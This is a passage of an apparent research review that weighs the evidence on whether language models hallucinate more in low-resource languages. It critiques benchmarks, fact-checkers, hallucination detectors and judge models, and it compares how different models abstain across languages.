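*MultiWikiQHalluA* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found higher hallucination rates in Danish and Icelandic than in English and German. Its source dataset covers 306 languages, but by May 2026 Thoresen and Smart had trained detectors for 21 languages and evaluated models in only these four. They tested open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, did worst. Up to 60% of its answers contained at least one hallucination, and its rate was highest in Icelandic.

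Four languages are weak evidence of a trend. If the amount of data made no difference and the four rates fell in a random order, the two smaller languages would still have the worst rates one time in six. The benchmark also has little to do with long answers, because it builds on Smart's *MultiWikiQA*, a reading comprehension dataset in which the model gets a Wikipedia article and the answer appears word for word in the text. Typical answers are "Saturn Award" and "April 2018".

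False alarms are especially harmful when the rate counts whole answers, because one wrongly flagged token makes a correct answer count as hallucinated. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of correct tokens, independently of one another, it would flag about 5% of correct answers with 5 tokens, 10% of those with 10 and 39% of those with 50. A language whose words break into more tokens would therefore get a higher rate even if the model made no more mistakes in it.

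*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) is older but provides better evidence on long answers. In this study, six open models wrote biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. The biographies were scored with FActScore, which uses one model to split a text into single facts and check each against Wikipedia. The study ran three versions of the test, varying the language of the request and the edition of Wikipedia. The table shows the average share of facts that Wikipedia supported.

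| Amount of data in the language | Asked in English, checked against English Wikipedia | Asked in the target language, checked against English Wikipedia | Asked in the target language, checked against that language's Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (English) | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| High (such as Spanish) | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Medium (such as Hindi) | 65% | 61% | 48% |
| Low (such as Swahili) | 57% | 48% | 44% |

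The share falls at every step in all three versions. The last column is the least trustworthy, because Wikipedia editions vary in quality and the model that checked the facts had to work in every language. The other two versions avoid these problems by translating the biographies into English before checking them, though translation errors could make an accurate biography look worse. The scoring also penalises texts with fewer than ten facts, and biographies in low-resource languages contained fewer facts on average. These effects could explain part of the drop, but they are unlikely to explain all 24 percentage points in the middle column.

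*Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages* (2025) also reports more hallucination in Hindi and Farsi than in Mandarin, for six models including GPT-4o. This evidence is weaker because it relies on automatic scores that don't always agree. In Mandarin, for example, the models' replies shared few words with the reference replies but scored well on factual consistency.

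### Why the studies disagree

One likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same people in every language, so any difference in the results must come from the language, the model's handling of it or the checking. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues took their questions from each language's own Wikipedia. These are closer to what speakers of the language might ask, but the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones, which could hide a real disadvantage in Sindhi.

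Which language has the higher hallucination rate can also depend on whether the rate is calculated by token or by claim. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens in Sindhi with three claims, one of them false, and 100 tokens in German with 12 claims, two of them false. The false parts take up six tokens in Sindhi and 12 in German. The hallucination rate is then higher in German by token (12% versus 6%) but higher in Sindhi by claim (33% versus 17%).

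There is some evidence that vague answers lower measured hallucination rates. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, asked models 99 questions about mpox in Burmese and counted the answers that contradicted the reference answer. With no examples in the prompt, SeaLLM, a small regional model, had a hallucination rate of 5%, against 11% for Google's Gemini 2.5, but 40% to 50% of SeaLLM's answers were generic. An answer that says very little rarely contradicts the reference but still counts in the total, so it lowers the rate. Nobody has checked whether this also explains Sindhi's low rate in the 30-language study.

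The studies also measure different failures. MultiWikiQHalluA tests whether a model's answers are supported by an article it is given, so a model that knows the facts could still do badly because it reads Icelandic poorly. The biographies test what the model can recall from memory. A shortage of data could harm reading and recall by different amounts.

Finally, the 30 languages in mFAVA leave out some in which we would expect models to hallucinate most. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had wanted to cover more language families, but GPT-4 wrote too poorly in languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil to produce usable test data. Leaving these languages out makes it harder to find any link between hallucination and the amount of data.

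On balance, the biographies are the best evidence because they hold the subject matter constant and the drop appears however the facts are checked. The 30-language study shows that the per-token hallucination rate doesn't necessarily rise as data shrinks, but answers in low-resource languages could still be less reliable, since the study's correction could hide a real difference and its questions vary by language.

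### Frontier models

All the long-answer rates above come from older open models, most of which were small even when they were released. No comparable study appears to have measured how often the leading models of 2026 hallucinate in long answers in each of many languages.

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, comes closest to answering this question. Its test of long-form writing in 141 languages measures whether a model stays in the language it was asked to use. The models all did well in high-resource languages but differed much more in low-resource ones. The test doesn't measure how often models invent facts, since a text in flawless Amharic can still contain them.

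HalluHard measures hallucination by fairly recent models in realistic conversations. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, while GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38% with web search. The questions are deliberately difficult and the published averages are not split by language, so they can't show whether the gap in the 2024 biographies has since narrowed.

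## Can the checker be trusted in every language?

The best evidence that models hallucinate more in low-resource languages comes from biographies written by models and checked by another model. If that checker wrongly rejects more claims in Bengali than in English, models will seem to hallucinate more in Bengali even when their answers are just as accurate. Researchers have compared several kinds of checker with human judgements and found that error rates differ between languages, sometimes by a lot.

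### How FActScore works

The checker in the biography study was a version of FActScore, which Yih, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, in *FActScore*, introduced in 2023 for English. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. "Marie Curie, a physicist born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three claims.
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim in a reference source, usually the person's Wikipedia article.
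3. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

FActScore therefore measures grounding in the reference source, although researchers often use it to estimate factuality.

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. English Wikipedia supports 14 of them, so the answer scores 70%. The article in the target language is shorter and supports only nine, so the same answer scores 45%.

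In English, the automated score is accurate on average. Yih and colleagues report an error rate below 2%. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method with a small open model and tested it on 44 biographies written by ChatGPT. The automated scores averaged 64.0%, compared with 62.6% from human annotators. But the errors on single biographies had a standard deviation of 13 points, so the method is much better at scoring a model over many answers than at scoring any one answer.

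### Where splitting, searching and judging go wrong

*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Kim, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested each step in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro wrote biographies in each language, and two native speakers per language checked the claims.

When GPT-3.5 split the biographies into claims, it made about 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. Many of these errors were missing details or claims that needed further splitting. More seriously, 19 of the claims it produced from 175 Bengali sentences weren't in the text, so a biography could lose points for something the checker made up. It produced no such claims from the Spanish sentences. GPT-4 made far fewer errors, and a small Gemma model trained for this task did no worse in Bengali than in Spanish, so this step looks fixable.

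The search step also got worse. Kim and colleagues compared a multilingual search program with the English one used in the original FActScore. For claims in English, the multilingual program's five passages included the English program's top choice 86% of the time, but this fell to 52% for the same claims in Bengali. If the search misses the right passage, even a perfect judge will mark a true claim as unsupported.

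As judges, GPT-4 gave higher scores than the annotators and Gemini Pro gave lower ones. GPT-4 was less accurate in languages with less data, while Gemini Pro's accuracy showed no clear trend. In 100 of the 180 disagreements between GPT-4 and the annotators that the researchers examined, the claim was true but the article didn't support GPT-4's verdict. GPT-4 seems to have relied on its own knowledge. That is a mistake if the aim is to measure grounding, but it may make the score a better measure of factuality when the article is short.

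### Short reference articles

The largest errors came from the reference source. Annotators checked claims in biographies of 32 people per language against both the Wikipedia article in that language and the whole internet. The table shows the share of supported claims in GPT-4's biographies.

| Method of checking | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, using the whole internet | 97.3% | 90.5% | 97.5% |
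| Annotators, using one Wikipedia article | 88.4% | 81.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Pro, using passages from that article | 72.8% | 73.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini Pro, using Google Search | 90.3% | 87.7% | 88.0% |

GPT-4 was as accurate in Bengali as in Spanish when its claims were checked against the whole internet, but 27 points less accurate in Bengali when they were checked against Wikipedia. The biographies covered different people in each language, so the first row doesn't fairly compare the languages. But the claims within each column are the same, and switching from the internet to Wikipedia lowered GPT-4's score by 36 points in Bengali and only 9 in Spanish. The Bengali drop is larger than the one in the invented example.

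This is a strong reason to distrust scores based on each language's own Wikipedia, including those in one version of the biography study. Chataigner and colleagues also checked claims against summaries of the Wikipedia articles, so the checker could reject true claims that appeared only further down the page.

Using Google Search brought Gemini Pro's scores much closer to those of annotators who used the internet, but it also made the checker more lenient. In Gemini Pro's Arabic biographies, the checker caught about 85% of the false claims with Wikipedia and 63% with Google Search. Kim and colleagues judged these methods mainly by accuracy, which hides this leniency. Only 2.5% of the claims in GPT-4's Bengali biographies were false, so a program that approved every claim would have been right 97.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the Google Search version.

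English Wikipedia isn't always a better reference either. It was less useful than Spanish or Arabic Wikipedia for checking text about locally well-known people. It was more useful than Bengali Wikipedia for every group, but checks of text about Bengali public figures were still less accurate than checks of text about international ones.

Shafayat and colleagues examined how the length of the reference affects errors. They translated Wikipedia articles from eight languages into English and used them as references in place of the English articles. Errors were fairly small with French, Spanish and German articles, and larger with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Korean ones. They decreased roughly linearly as article length increased.

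The pattern held for 100 people per language chosen for their unusually long articles. Even these articles were much shorter than the English ones on the same people. The Swahili articles averaged 866 words in translation, compared with 5,003 for the English ones. The Spanish articles averaged 3,354 words, compared with 6,896.

Shafayat and colleagues reduced the error to nearly zero by pooling articles from the European languages or from all eight languages. Pooling articles from only the Asian languages left an error of about 20 points. But a local politician may have only one short article across all languages, so pooling isn't always possible.

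### Translating answers into English

Another option is to translate the answers into English and check them with English tools. Shafayat and colleagues tested whether translation itself distorts the score. They took English biographies that people had already checked, then used GPT-4 to translate them into eight languages and GPT-3.5 to translate them back. The scores ranged from 1.5 points too high for Swahili to 4 points too low for Chinese. When they used Google Translate to translate back into English, the Chinese score was almost 9 points too low.

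With a good translator, these errors are much smaller than those caused by short references. However, the test is easier than real use because GPT-4 had translated the texts from English into fluent prose. A weak model's garbled Swahili would be harder to translate faithfully.

In one of two other checks of the method, Chataigner and colleagues scored English Wikipedia texts against themselves. The scores should always have been 100%, but they typically fell between 90% and 100%, so the checker rejects some claims that the reference contains. This test can't show whether the checker also accepts unsupported claims, because a checker that accepted every claim would score 100%.

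The researchers also worded each request for a biography in three ways, and the scores varied more between wordings in low-resource languages. The checker may not have caused this variation, because the models wrote a new biography each time. Biographies in low-resource languages also contained fewer claims (an average of 34, against 82 in English, in one version of the study), and a percentage based on fewer claims varies more.

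The penalty for short answers makes this worse. Under the published formula, an answer with five claims, all correct, would score 17%. An answer with ten claims, all correct, would score 41%, but one with eleven would score 100%, so the formula may contain a misprint.

All these tests of FActScore date from 2024. Current models probably split and judge claims better, but they still can't confirm a claim when the article they check it against lacks the relevant fact. No published study appears to have repeated the full set of tests with the leading models of 2026. More recent work has looked at other kinds of checker.

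### Detectors that use no reference text

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors that don't look anything up. One is a small classifier, trained on examples of correct and incorrect answers, that reads the model's internal activity as the model starts to answer. The other two, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, ask the model the same question several times and treat inconsistent answers as a warning sign. They need no training, but they were less accurate than the classifier.

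The researchers built the mTREx question set by translating facts from an English dataset into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. It has about 2,500 questions per language on each of three topics: capitals, the countries where places are located, and official languages. They also used multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities in every language except Urdu. Four Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered the questions.

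The study scores detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. The table shows approximate averages over the four models for questions about capitals, using a version of the classifier that takes the model's attention scores as input.

| Language | Models' accuracy | AUROC, trained in the same language | AUROC, trained only in English | AUROC, trained in all five languages |
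|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| German | 64% | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| Hindi | 32% | 70% | 54% | 68% |
| Bengali | 28% | 71% | 56% | 71% |
| Urdu | 26% | 70% | 52% | 67% |

When the detector was trained on data in the language being tested, its performance dropped far less across languages than the models' did. But it was barely better than guessing in Urdu when trained only on English data. Its stability therefore depends on having labelled answers in each language, in this case about 2,000 per language for each topic and model.

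To compare the two declines, Datta and colleagues introduced a measure called TPHR:

TPHR = log₁₀(change in the model's accuracy / change in the detector's AUROC)

Both changes are measured from the English scores, regardless of direction. For example, the largest Llama model's accuracy on capitals fell from 86% in English to about 37% in Bengali. The AUROC of its detector, which reads a different part of the model's internal activity, fell from 80% to about 69%. The ratio of these drops, 49 points to 11, is about 4.5, which gives a TPHR of 0.65. A TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC.

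TPHR can be exaggerated when the detector's AUROC changes very little. The larger Mistral model has a TPHR of 1.7 on the same questions because its detector's AUROC changed by only one point. A two-point change would have halved the ratio.

TPHR also doesn't account for the difference in chance levels, which are 25% for accuracy on the multiple-choice humanities questions and 50% for the detector's AUROC. From English to Bengali, the models' average accuracy on these questions fell from 66% to about 42%, and the detector's AUROC fell from 79% to about 62%. The models therefore went from 41 points above chance to 17, and the detector from 29 to 12, so both lost nearly 60% of their advantage over guessing. The finding that detectors hold up better is convincing for mTREx, but much less so for these questions.

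The marking method may have added to the models' decline. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer, so a different spelling of a place name could count as a hallucination. In manual checks, this rule was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages.

### Judge models and human experts

Researchers often have a judge model score long answers to practical questions instead of checking every claim. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.5 compared each answer with an expert-approved reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including completeness and safety. The answer's overall score is the average of the five.

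Medical experts then rated 45 of the same answers in each of three languages. The last column of the table shows the concordance coefficient, which is 1 if the two sets of scores are identical and close to 0 if they barely agree.

| Language | Experts' average | GPT-5.5's average | GPT-5.5 within one point of the experts | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 96% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 89% | 0.56 |
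| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64% | 0.11 |

GPT-5.5's average scores are nearly the same in all three languages, possibly because the researchers chose questions to cover a range of scores, but the experts' averages differ. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.9 in both Japanese and Thai, while the experts averaged 4.7 in Japanese and 3.8 in Thai. GPT-5.5 may score Japanese answers more harshly, or the Japanese experts may have been more generous. Bilingual doctors who rated answers in two languages could help settle this, but each language had its own experts.

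Agreement was best in Thai, which HealMed classes as a lower-resource language, so the amount of data in a language doesn't predict these results. Good agreement in one language is therefore weak evidence of good agreement in another.

The experts did not check GPT-5.5's scores in Swahili or Zulu, where those scores matter most. The models' average score was 0.94 points lower in Swahili than in English and 1.26 points lower in Zulu. GPT-5.5 and the experts differed by 0.76 points in Japanese, so a similar error could account for much of the Swahili drop. The models still seem to be worse in these languages. On HealMed's multiple-choice and logic questions, which need no judge, average accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili and 29 in Zulu.

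The wording of the questions may also affect the judge. When experts corrected the machine-translated questions and reference answers, GPT-5.5's scores usually fell slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest the model may favour the literal phrasing of machine translation.

*MEMERAG* (2025) tests judge models on answers that other models write from retrieved documents. Its questions were originally written in each language, which avoids translation errors. But the questions differ between languages, so a judge might do worse in one language only because the questions are harder. MEMERAG is therefore better for choosing a judge within a language than for comparing languages.

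### What a human-checked sample can correct

A random sample of human-checked claims can correct a checker's average error in a given language. Suppose a checker approves 45% of the claims in a model's Bengali answers, and native speakers check a random 400 of those claims using the whole internet. Of the 180 that the checker approved, 171 (95%) are true. Of the 220 that it rejected, 110 (50%) are also true. The corrected share of true claims is

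0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.50 ≈ 70%

Unlike in the 30-language study, the researchers here measure error rates on the answers they want to score, so they don't have to assume that rates from other texts apply.

If the claims are independent, the margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of about 4.5 points, so a checker this poor adds little. If 95% of both its approvals and its rejections were right, the margin would shrink to about 2 points. In practice, claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so it is better to check a few claims from each of many answers than every claim in a few answers.

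The people checking the sample should see the whole answer as well as the separate claims, or they won't notice claims that the checker added while splitting the text. A second person should check some of the claims to measure how often annotators disagree. Each language and each model needs its own sample, because a checker's errors depend on both. The sample corrects only the average, so a user still can't rely on the checker's verdict on a particular claim.

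The cost of having people check biographies is modest. Yih and colleagues estimated that people would have charged $26,000 to check 6,500 English texts, or $4 per text. At that price, checking 100 biographies in each of 19 languages would cost about $7,600 per model. Recruiting qualified people can be a bigger obstacle than cost. Chen and colleagues could not recruit enough clinicians to check GPT-5.5's scores in every language.

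## Is a wrong answer a gap in knowledge or a problem with the language?

Suppose someone asks a model in Yorùbá, one of Nigeria's main languages, how many children the average Nigerian woman has, and a reliable checker marks the answer as wrong. There are four possible explanations:

- The model never learned the figure, so it would be wrong in any language.
- The model learned the figure from English text but can't reach it from a question in Yorùbá, because it misreads the question or because the question doesn't trigger the right memory.
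- The model has the right figure but can't express it properly in Yorùbá.
- The model doesn't have the figure and guesses when it should abstain.

A benchmark can distinguish a gap in knowledge from a problem with the language by changing one thing at a time. If a model answers a question wrongly in Yorùbá, asking the same question in English shows whether it can produce the fact. If it can, asking in Yorùbá for an answer in English shows whether the problem is expressing the answer in Yorùbá. The benchmark can detect guessing only if it grades abstentions separately from wrong answers. Failure in every language doesn't quite prove that the model lacks the fact, since a model can store a fact that a plain question doesn't bring out.

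### Separating the country from the language

Comparing English questions about the United States with Yorùbá questions about Nigeria changes the country and the language together. To separate them, researchers can ask about every country in every language. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 80% | 40% |
| Asked in language X | 60% | 30% |

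Differences within a row come from the country, since the language is fixed, and differences within a column come from the language. Switching from English to language X lowers the score by 20 points for country A and only 10 for country B, because the model had fewer correct answers to lose for country B. The effects are therefore easier to compare as proportions. Changing the language cuts the score by a quarter for both countries, while changing the country from A to B halves it in both languages.

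*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) used this design with real models. Native speakers at a Nigerian university wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, adapting it where necessary, and took the correct answers from official statistics. Claude Opus 5 judged the replies. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models, which answered in the language of the question.

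| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters far more than language. In English, the models scored 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on those about Britain and the United States, while switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points. But the same switch lowered scores on the British and American questions by 22 to 24 points, which is more than the 16-point gap between countries when the questions were in Yorùbá.

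The effects are more consistent when measured as proportions. Asking about Nigeria instead of the other countries reduces correct answers by about 60% in every language, and asking in Yorùbá instead of English reduces them by about 45% for every country. The country still matters more than the language, but by much less than the comparison of 30 points with 9 suggests.

### The strongest models and the missing statistics

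These averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows accuracy on the Nigerian questions. The last two are small models that developers adapted to African languages.

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
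| Qwen3 (235B) | 18% | 16% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| N-ATLaS (8B) | 15% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| AfroLlama-V1 (8B) | 11% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 5% |

Each score comes from only 100 questions, so the margin of error on a score of 28% is about 9 points. GPT-5.6's slightly higher score in Igbo than in English could therefore easily be due to chance.

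The top three models scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions in English. When these questions were asked in the Nigerian languages, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 kept nearly all of their accuracy, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of theirs. The two strongest models struggle mainly because they can't produce the Nigerian figures in any language. The weaker models also have serious trouble with the languages themselves.

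Afolabi and colleagues then repeated the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. The change in average accuracy ranged from −0.9 points (Hausa) to +1.9 points (Yorùbá), so they concluded that the models' difficulty wasn't in expressing the answers. This test is weaker than it looks because the answers to 89 of the 100 Nigerian questions are numbers, which a model can write in digits in any of these languages. The models also answered so few of these questions correctly in English that there was little lost accuracy to recover. Repeating the test on the British and American questions, where asking in Yorùbá lowers accuracy by over 20 points, would be more informative.

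The choice of facts also limits what the benchmark can show about Nigeria. The answers to 81 of the questions come from a single 2025 document, the final report of a 2024 health survey. AfroLlama-V1 dates from 2024, so it can't have learned from that report. Afolabi and colleagues reply that old statistics are just as hard, since the models scored only 9.2% on items about the 2006 census. But that score comes from just three questions, with 11 correct answers out of 120 across all models and languages.

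Their English-only test of Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries is better evidence that statistics are unusually hard. It scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn little from numbers in the tables of PDF reports. They also point out that language was the bigger obstacle in Afri-MCQA, a benchmark of everyday African culture. The two results are compatible, because a model that answers cultural questions well in English can lose more accuracy when the language changes.

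### Facts documented in one language

The Nigerian survey reports are in English, so an English question is a sensible test of whether a model knows a figure from them. For other facts, English may be the wrong language to test in. For example, Tobias Meister, the usual German dubbing voice of Brad Pitt, is well known in Germany but has an article only in the German Wikipedia.

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses 384 facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. Gemini wrote a question about each fact, and people checked the questions and their translations into the other 11 languages. A model that answers correctly in German but not in Korean has the fact but can't use it in Korean.

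The benchmark's main score is the share of facts that a model gets right in both the source language and the target language. Its transfer score is the same share, counting only facts that the model got right in the source language. In early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had a main score of about 42% and a transfer score of 65%. Dividing the main score by the transfer score shows that it got about 64% of the facts right in the source language. Out of 100 facts, then, it missed 36 in the source language and got another 22 or so right there but wrong in the target language. The loss between languages is probably slightly larger, because the source language appears to count as one of the 12 targets.

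Hints helped show where the transfer failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62% without hints and 70% when the prompt named the source language. The name of a language doesn't reveal the answer, so the model must have stored some facts that it had failed to recall. Adding the article's title raised the score to 76%, although a title can contain the answer, as "Tobias Meister" would. With the article's text, the score reached 96%. The model could therefore nearly always understand the question and express the answer, which is stronger evidence against an expression problem than the switch to English answers in NaijaFacts.

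Transfer was much better between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew from German to Indonesian, but only 24% from Portuguese to Japanese. These extremes are based on only 16 questions from German and 28 from Portuguese. The method also assumes that if Wikipedia has no article on a subject in a language, the model saw little about that subject in that language. Where this is wrong, the benchmark will count a fact as transferred when the model learned it directly.

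The newest scores come from *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), which reports accuracy in the target languages instead of the original main score. Claude Opus 4.7 got 45% right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 44%, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 25% and Claude Haiku 4.5 21%. Opus 4.7 had a gap of 10 points between source and target languages. If that is the simple difference in accuracy, Opus 4.7 got about 56% right in the source languages, so it missed more facts because it didn't know them than because it failed to transfer them between languages. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of only 2 points, but that is less impressive given that it got only about a quarter of the answers right.

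The amount of data in the target language may matter less than the script. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025), GPT-5 scored 45.3% on ECLeKTic when facts had to transfer from high-resource to low-resource languages, and 45.8% when they had to transfer between high-resource languages. But all 12 languages in ECLeKTic are widely used online compared with Yorùbá or Igbo, so this result may not extend to those two.

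### Right answers in the wrong language

Sometimes a model answers in the wrong language. Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025), in *BHRAM-IL*, count this as "language hallucination", even when the answer is true. Their benchmark has 36,047 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, and they tested 14 open models on 10,265 of them. The questions range from short facts to maths problems and sorting events by date. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated most of the questions from English, and bilingual reviewers checked about 10% of the dataset.

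The average score over all models and tasks rose from 0.23 to 0.385 after what Terdalkar and colleagues call a language correction. For a factual question, the original score requires an exact match with the answer in the question's language. If the expected answer is "दिल्ली" and the model writes "Delhi", it scores zero. The corrected score compares the reply with the English answer instead, so "Delhi" counts. It also accepts slight spelling differences from the reference answer in any language.

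The correction makes both changes together, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.385 doesn't measure how much wrong-language replies alone lowered the score. On questions about India's physical geography, 28% of replies were in the wrong language, and the correction raised the score from 0.10 to 0.38. If language alone explained this increase, almost every wrong-language reply would have to be correct, compared with about one in seven of the others. That is very unlikely, so the looser matching must account for a good part of it.

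The score of 0.23 averages exact matches on factual questions with different measures for other tasks, including how well a model puts jumbled words in order, so it does not mean that the models hallucinated 77% of the time.

Giving the instructions in the language of the question instead of in English reduced wrong-language errors in 11 of the 14 models. In Google's smallest Gemma 3 model, they fell from 47% to 20% of replies. But the change didn't make the models more accurate. The original score fell in 13 of them and stayed the same in the other.

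### Accepting false statements

Wrong answers to factual questions can also come from a tendency to answer yes. *SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made four false versions of each by replacing its subject or object with a random or a more plausible one. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the true and false versions into sentences in eight languages, and models had to label each sentence true or false.

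The table shows some of the results, using only the false statements with a plausible but wrong subject. Calling every statement true, or every statement false, would give an average of 50%.

| Model and language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 85% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 88% | 29% | 59% |
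| Qwen3 14B, English | 58% | 69% | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B, Korean | 22% | 75% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Korean | 67% | 85% | 76% |

Park and colleagues emphasise that Llama rejected far fewer false statements in Korean than in German, a gap of 26 points. Part of this gap comes from a stronger tendency to answer "true" in Korean, where Llama also accepted slightly more of the true statements. When accuracy on true and false statements is averaged, the gap is 12 points. Llama is therefore worse at telling true from false in Korean, but the 26-point gap exaggerates how much worse. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean.

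Qwen3 shows the opposite pattern. It rejected more false statements in Korean than in English, but it also failed to accept most of the true ones, and its average is no better than guessing. "Unsure" replies count as wrong in both columns, which lowers its scores somewhat.

Gemini 2.5 Flash performed more evenly across languages, though it had the advantage of judging sentences it had written. Some of the "false" statements may also be true, since Park and colleagues checked only that Wikidata didn't contain them. That would lower the scores in every language but wouldn't explain the gap between German and Korean.

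All the models, including Llama, were given the same facts in every language, and the researchers kept only facts whose names existed in all eight languages. A model's tendency to answer "true" or "false" can still change with the language, as Mistral Nemo's did between tasks in BenHalluEval.

### Guessing more in Arabic than in English

NaijaFacts can't show how often models guess, because it told them to reply with only an answer and marked refusals as wrong. The best evidence on abstention in two languages comes from *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a new family of Arabic-focused models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners. In it, the developers compare their own models with competitors' and highlight abstention, where theirs do best.

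A model translated the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified into Arabic, and people checked the translations. The main measure is how often a model abstains on the questions it does not answer correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on fewer than 2% of these questions in either language, while Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 41% in Arabic and 63% in English.

Like AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, these percentages leave out the questions that each model got right. The full counts can be worked out from the published abstention rates and F-scores:

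| Model | Language | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | English | 722 | 276 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Arabic | 722 | 274 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | English | 752 | 248 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Arabic | 729 | 271 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | English | 256 | 272 | 472 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Arabic | 249 | 445 | 306 |
| Jais 3 375B | English | 30 | 63 | 907 |
| Jais 3 375B | Arabic | 54 | 220 | 726 |

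On these questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash show nearly as much knowledge in Arabic as in English, and they guess almost every time they lack the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 got almost the same number of questions right in both languages, but gave 445 wrong answers in Arabic and 272 in English because it abstained less often in Arabic. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would miss this increase of over 60% in wrong answers.

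It is unclear why Claude guesses more in Arabic. It may be worse at recognising gaps in its knowledge when asked in Arabic, or the wording of the translated questions may make it more likely to answer. The judge could also have treated hedged replies differently in the two languages.

The largest Jais 3 model abstained on 77% of the Arabic questions that it didn't answer correctly, and gave about half as many wrong answers as Claude. But it got 5% of the Arabic questions right, compared with 25% for Claude and 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it did attempt an answer in Arabic, it was wrong 80% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its Arabic F-score was 8.5, while other open models of similar size scored between 26.5 and 53.0.

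Some of that low accuracy comes from abstaining and some from a lack of knowledge. These results all come from models set to think at length before answering. When the researchers set the Jais 3 models to think less, the models abstained on fewer than 3% of the questions they didn't get right, in both languages, and the F-score of every Jais 3 model rose. The models could evidently have answered more questions correctly at the longer setting, but with less thinking they also went back to guessing when they lacked the knowledge.

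## What goes wrong when an English benchmark is translated?

To show which languages a model fails in, a translated question must mean the same thing as the original. A wrong or unclear translation lowers the model's score and makes it look weaker in that language than it is. In a hallucination benchmark, a sensible answer to a faulty question may also count as a hallucination.

### What developers report

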